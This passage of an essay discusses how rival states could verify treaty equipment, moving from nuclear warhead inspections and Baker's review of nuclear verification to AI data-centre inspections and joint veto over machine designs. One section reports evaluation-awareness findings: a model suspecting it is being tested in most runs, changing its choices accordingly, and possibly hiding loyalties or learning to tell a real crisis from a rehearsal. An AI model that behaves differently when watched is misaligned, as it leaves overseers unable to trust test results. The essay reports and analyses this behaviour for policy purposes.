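Random selection can reduce this risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two sides build ten identical boxes and the host stores them. On inspection day, the inspectors pick one box at random to use and four more to take home and dismantle. If the host has altered one box, the inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of using it. If it has altered two, they have a 20 per cent chance of using one of them, but also a four in nine chance of then dismantling the other, so the host gets away with cheating about 11 per cent of the time. If it has altered three or more, its chance of success falls below 10 per cent.

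Random selection works only if taking a box apart would reveal tampering. It would not have helped Crypto AG's customers, because the flaw was in the design and every machine had it. A treaty would therefore need joint design to guard against flaws shared by every machine, as well as random selection to detect tampering with individual ones.

Britain and Norway tried to build an information barrier together. Their engineers used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of weapons material, so that Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, would not learn how to make one. The two countries also rehearsed an inspection in June 2009, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon and Britain playing the non-nuclear state that sent inspectors. They swapped roles the following year. In a paper for the 2010 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, which the United Nations (2010) published, the two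 governments described the work as a process of building trust and co-operation. A later paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, gives one of its aims as exploring how a state without nuclear weapons could take part in verification.

Britain and the United States have collaborated on the same problem for longer. The US Department of Energy (2017) reported that in 15 years of joint research, the two countries had identified some promising methods, ruled out others, and gained more experienced experts. Both countries still had to develop much of the equipment.

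These projects show that two governments can design such a device without revealing their secrets. They are weaker evidence about trust between enemies, because all three countries are NATO allies. The United States and Russia worked on information barriers with the International Atomic Energy Agency between 1996 and 2002, but they never used the resulting system. No arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to check warheads.

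Governments have done better with simpler equipment. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the verification of treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and nuclear test bans. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, and the systems caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker earlier systems failed, most notably in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb despite inspections. The record can't include undiscovered failures, but it suggests that rivals can rely on cameras, seals and seismic stations when each side can check how the equipment works. Baker also lists limiting partiality among the pressures on negotiators, so the states that built these systems had to deal with a version of Khrushchev's worry.

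### Equipment that both sides of an AI agreement could trust

Researchers on AI agreements have run into the same problem as the warhead scientists. A government may want proof that a rival's data centre is not training a forbidden model, but the rival will not want to reveal what the centre is doing instead. Scher and Thiergart considered having each data centre log its computations so that inspectors could repeat a sample and compare the results. The inspectors would have to do this on computers that both sides trust not to leak the work, and the two researchers call such a shared facility "a tall order".

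They also discuss secure areas inside AI chips that run only code both sides have approved. One government could supply a test and the other a model, and neither would see the other's secrets. This is close to an information barrier for software. But the protection on existing chips may not withstand a determined and well-funded state, the kind of opponent each side would face in a treaty between great powers.

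Their more practical suggestion is to rely on physical access instead of clever equipment. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to show that none have gone missing. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast links inside the group and a link to the outside that is fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to help train a large model efficiently. Checking this limit would require physical access but not access to the code, and American and Chinese engineers would have little trouble agreeing on how much data a cable can carry.

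Foreign inspections are intrusive. A government that refuses inspectors because it fears spies, as Khrushchev did, will prefer the sophisticated chip, although it will find the chip much harder to check. States may have to choose between letting a rival's people into their facilities and trusting a device that few people understand. Baker gives some reason to hope that they would choose inspectors, noting that the superpowers eventually told each other where their nuclear bases were and let inspectors visit them.

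A more ambitious possibility is an AI system that both sides trust to examine each other's models. Like an information barrier, it could read everything and report only its conclusion, but it could also handle questions too complicated for a simple pass mark. Scher and Thiergart say this would be very useful but depends on favourable developments in AI. It also assumes that both sides can establish what the examining system is like, which again raises the question of how to check a machine that makes judgements.

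### A model that suspects a test

A jointly built device can reassure rivals if their engineers understand how it works, as they can with a counter or a lock. An advanced AI model consists of billions of numbers that its developers set by training, and both governments could hold a complete copy without being able to predict what it would do in a crisis. They would have to rely heavily on tests, such as swapping the names of the two states in a case file to see whether the model's answer changes.

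Tests are less informative if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published findings on how well people can oversee the newest models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who examined the models before release, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

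Evidence that an AI model can suspect it is being tested bears directly on the idea of testing an enforcer for bias. Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of the runs of one test, according to a Chinese account of the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's own audit also found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices in 43 per cent of the conversations it examined, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cited these figures and objected that the company had said little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

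Governments would need to know whether a model that behaves differently during tests is only being more careful or is hiding a preference for one side. If it is only being more careful, a good result overstates its care but may still show that it has no favourite. If it is hiding a preference, the result is worthless. A model that suspects a test nearly all the time might also behave well in real use for the same reason. American diplomats thought that Hammarskjöld became more accommodating to Lumumba partly because other governments were watching him, and constant suspicion might discipline a machine in a similar way. Relying on this would be risky, since the model might learn to tell a real crisis from a rehearsal.

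Hidden loyalties in an AI system might also escape testing, although Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as low. That rating would not reassure Beijing much, because it comes from the American company that built the models.

Joint checking is therefore a good answer to the designer objection for simple machines, but a much weaker one for advanced models, which states would want for cases that no simple rule covers. Under a sensible treaty, states would use jointly checked counters and seals wherever they could, and treat an AI system's judgement as advice for people to argue about. Two governments could each bring their own model and compare the answers, as the researchers did with their American and Chinese judges. If the models agreed, neither government could easily complain that the answer came from a foreign design, but the governments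 would still have to negotiate the cases where the models disagreed.

### From a veto on decisions to a veto on designs

If three rivals build a machine together, each can refuse to approve the design. Khrushchev's three-party veto therefore remains, but the rivals use it when they set up the system and whenever they update it, rather than on each decision the machine makes.

The test-ban talks show why this can be an improvement. The Soviet member of the proposed council could have blocked an inspection after the other states had given up their own tests. With a jointly designed system, Moscow would have had to accept or reject the inspection criteria before any state gave up testing. It might well have rejected them, as it did in practice, and there would have been no treaty on those terms. But the other governments would have known Moscow's position in time to keep their freedom to test.

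States also know less about their own interests at the founding. A government that might later accuse a rival, or be accused itself, has a reason to want accurate detectors and fair procedures. Once instruments have recorded a tremor on its territory, it has a strong reason to want them to be wrong. Founding states can also trade concessions, with one giving way on the number of inspections and another on who staffs them. These arguments are strongest when the machine will make many similar decisions and nobody can predict whom they will hurt.

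The advantage shrinks when a state can predict the results. In the test-ban talks, the Soviet Union already knew that inspections would reveal more of its secrets than of the United States', so it argued over the criteria much as it would have argued over each inspection. A founding veto then prevents an unfair machine, but it may also prevent any machine from being built. Three negotiators who can each reject the whole design may take years to agree, and a fast-moving technology could advance faster than their talks.

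Any agreement also preserves the balance of power that existed when it was made, as Khrushchev complained of the Security Council. India or Brazil would have a similar complaint by 2040 about a machine that the United States and China designed in 2027, particularly if the two founders had to approve every change. Other states would have to trust the machine. Each founder could at least keep the other from cheating it, but nothing would stop the two from agreeing on a design that suited them both at everyone else's expense.

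Updates are the hardest part, because they bring the veto back when states again know what they stand to gain. Even if each of three approvers refused only one update in 20, about one in seven would fail. If the rules expire, as they do on Aarne and Petrie's chips, each refusal threatens everyone's data centres. If the old rules stay in force instead, a state that does well under them can block every change.

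Repairs raise a worse problem. Suppose one state has secretly found a way around the machine, and engineers from another discover the flaw. The first state can refuse to sign the repair on the plausible ground that the new code might contain a hidden flaw. After Crypto AG, nobody could call that worry absurd. The founders could let two of the three states approve urgent repairs, but then somebody has to decide whether a change is a repair or a new rule. Two allies could use that decision to push through a change that hurts the third.

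The founders could make this less dangerous. They could agree in advance on a schedule of lower limits, so that a tighter cap takes effect unless all of them vote to stop it. They could test a repair on equipment that each side has checked, and they could let any member leave with enough notice for the others to react. They could also start small. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and that Washington and Moscow inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they inspected the long-range ones. A modest machine that counts chips would give rivals some experience of approving updates together while a deadlock would still do little harm.

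Joint design is therefore most useful for a machine with a narrow, measurable task that seldom needs new instructions. A machine carrying out the Congo mandate would have needed new instructions on the night of 5 September, when each superpower already knew which instructions it wanted.
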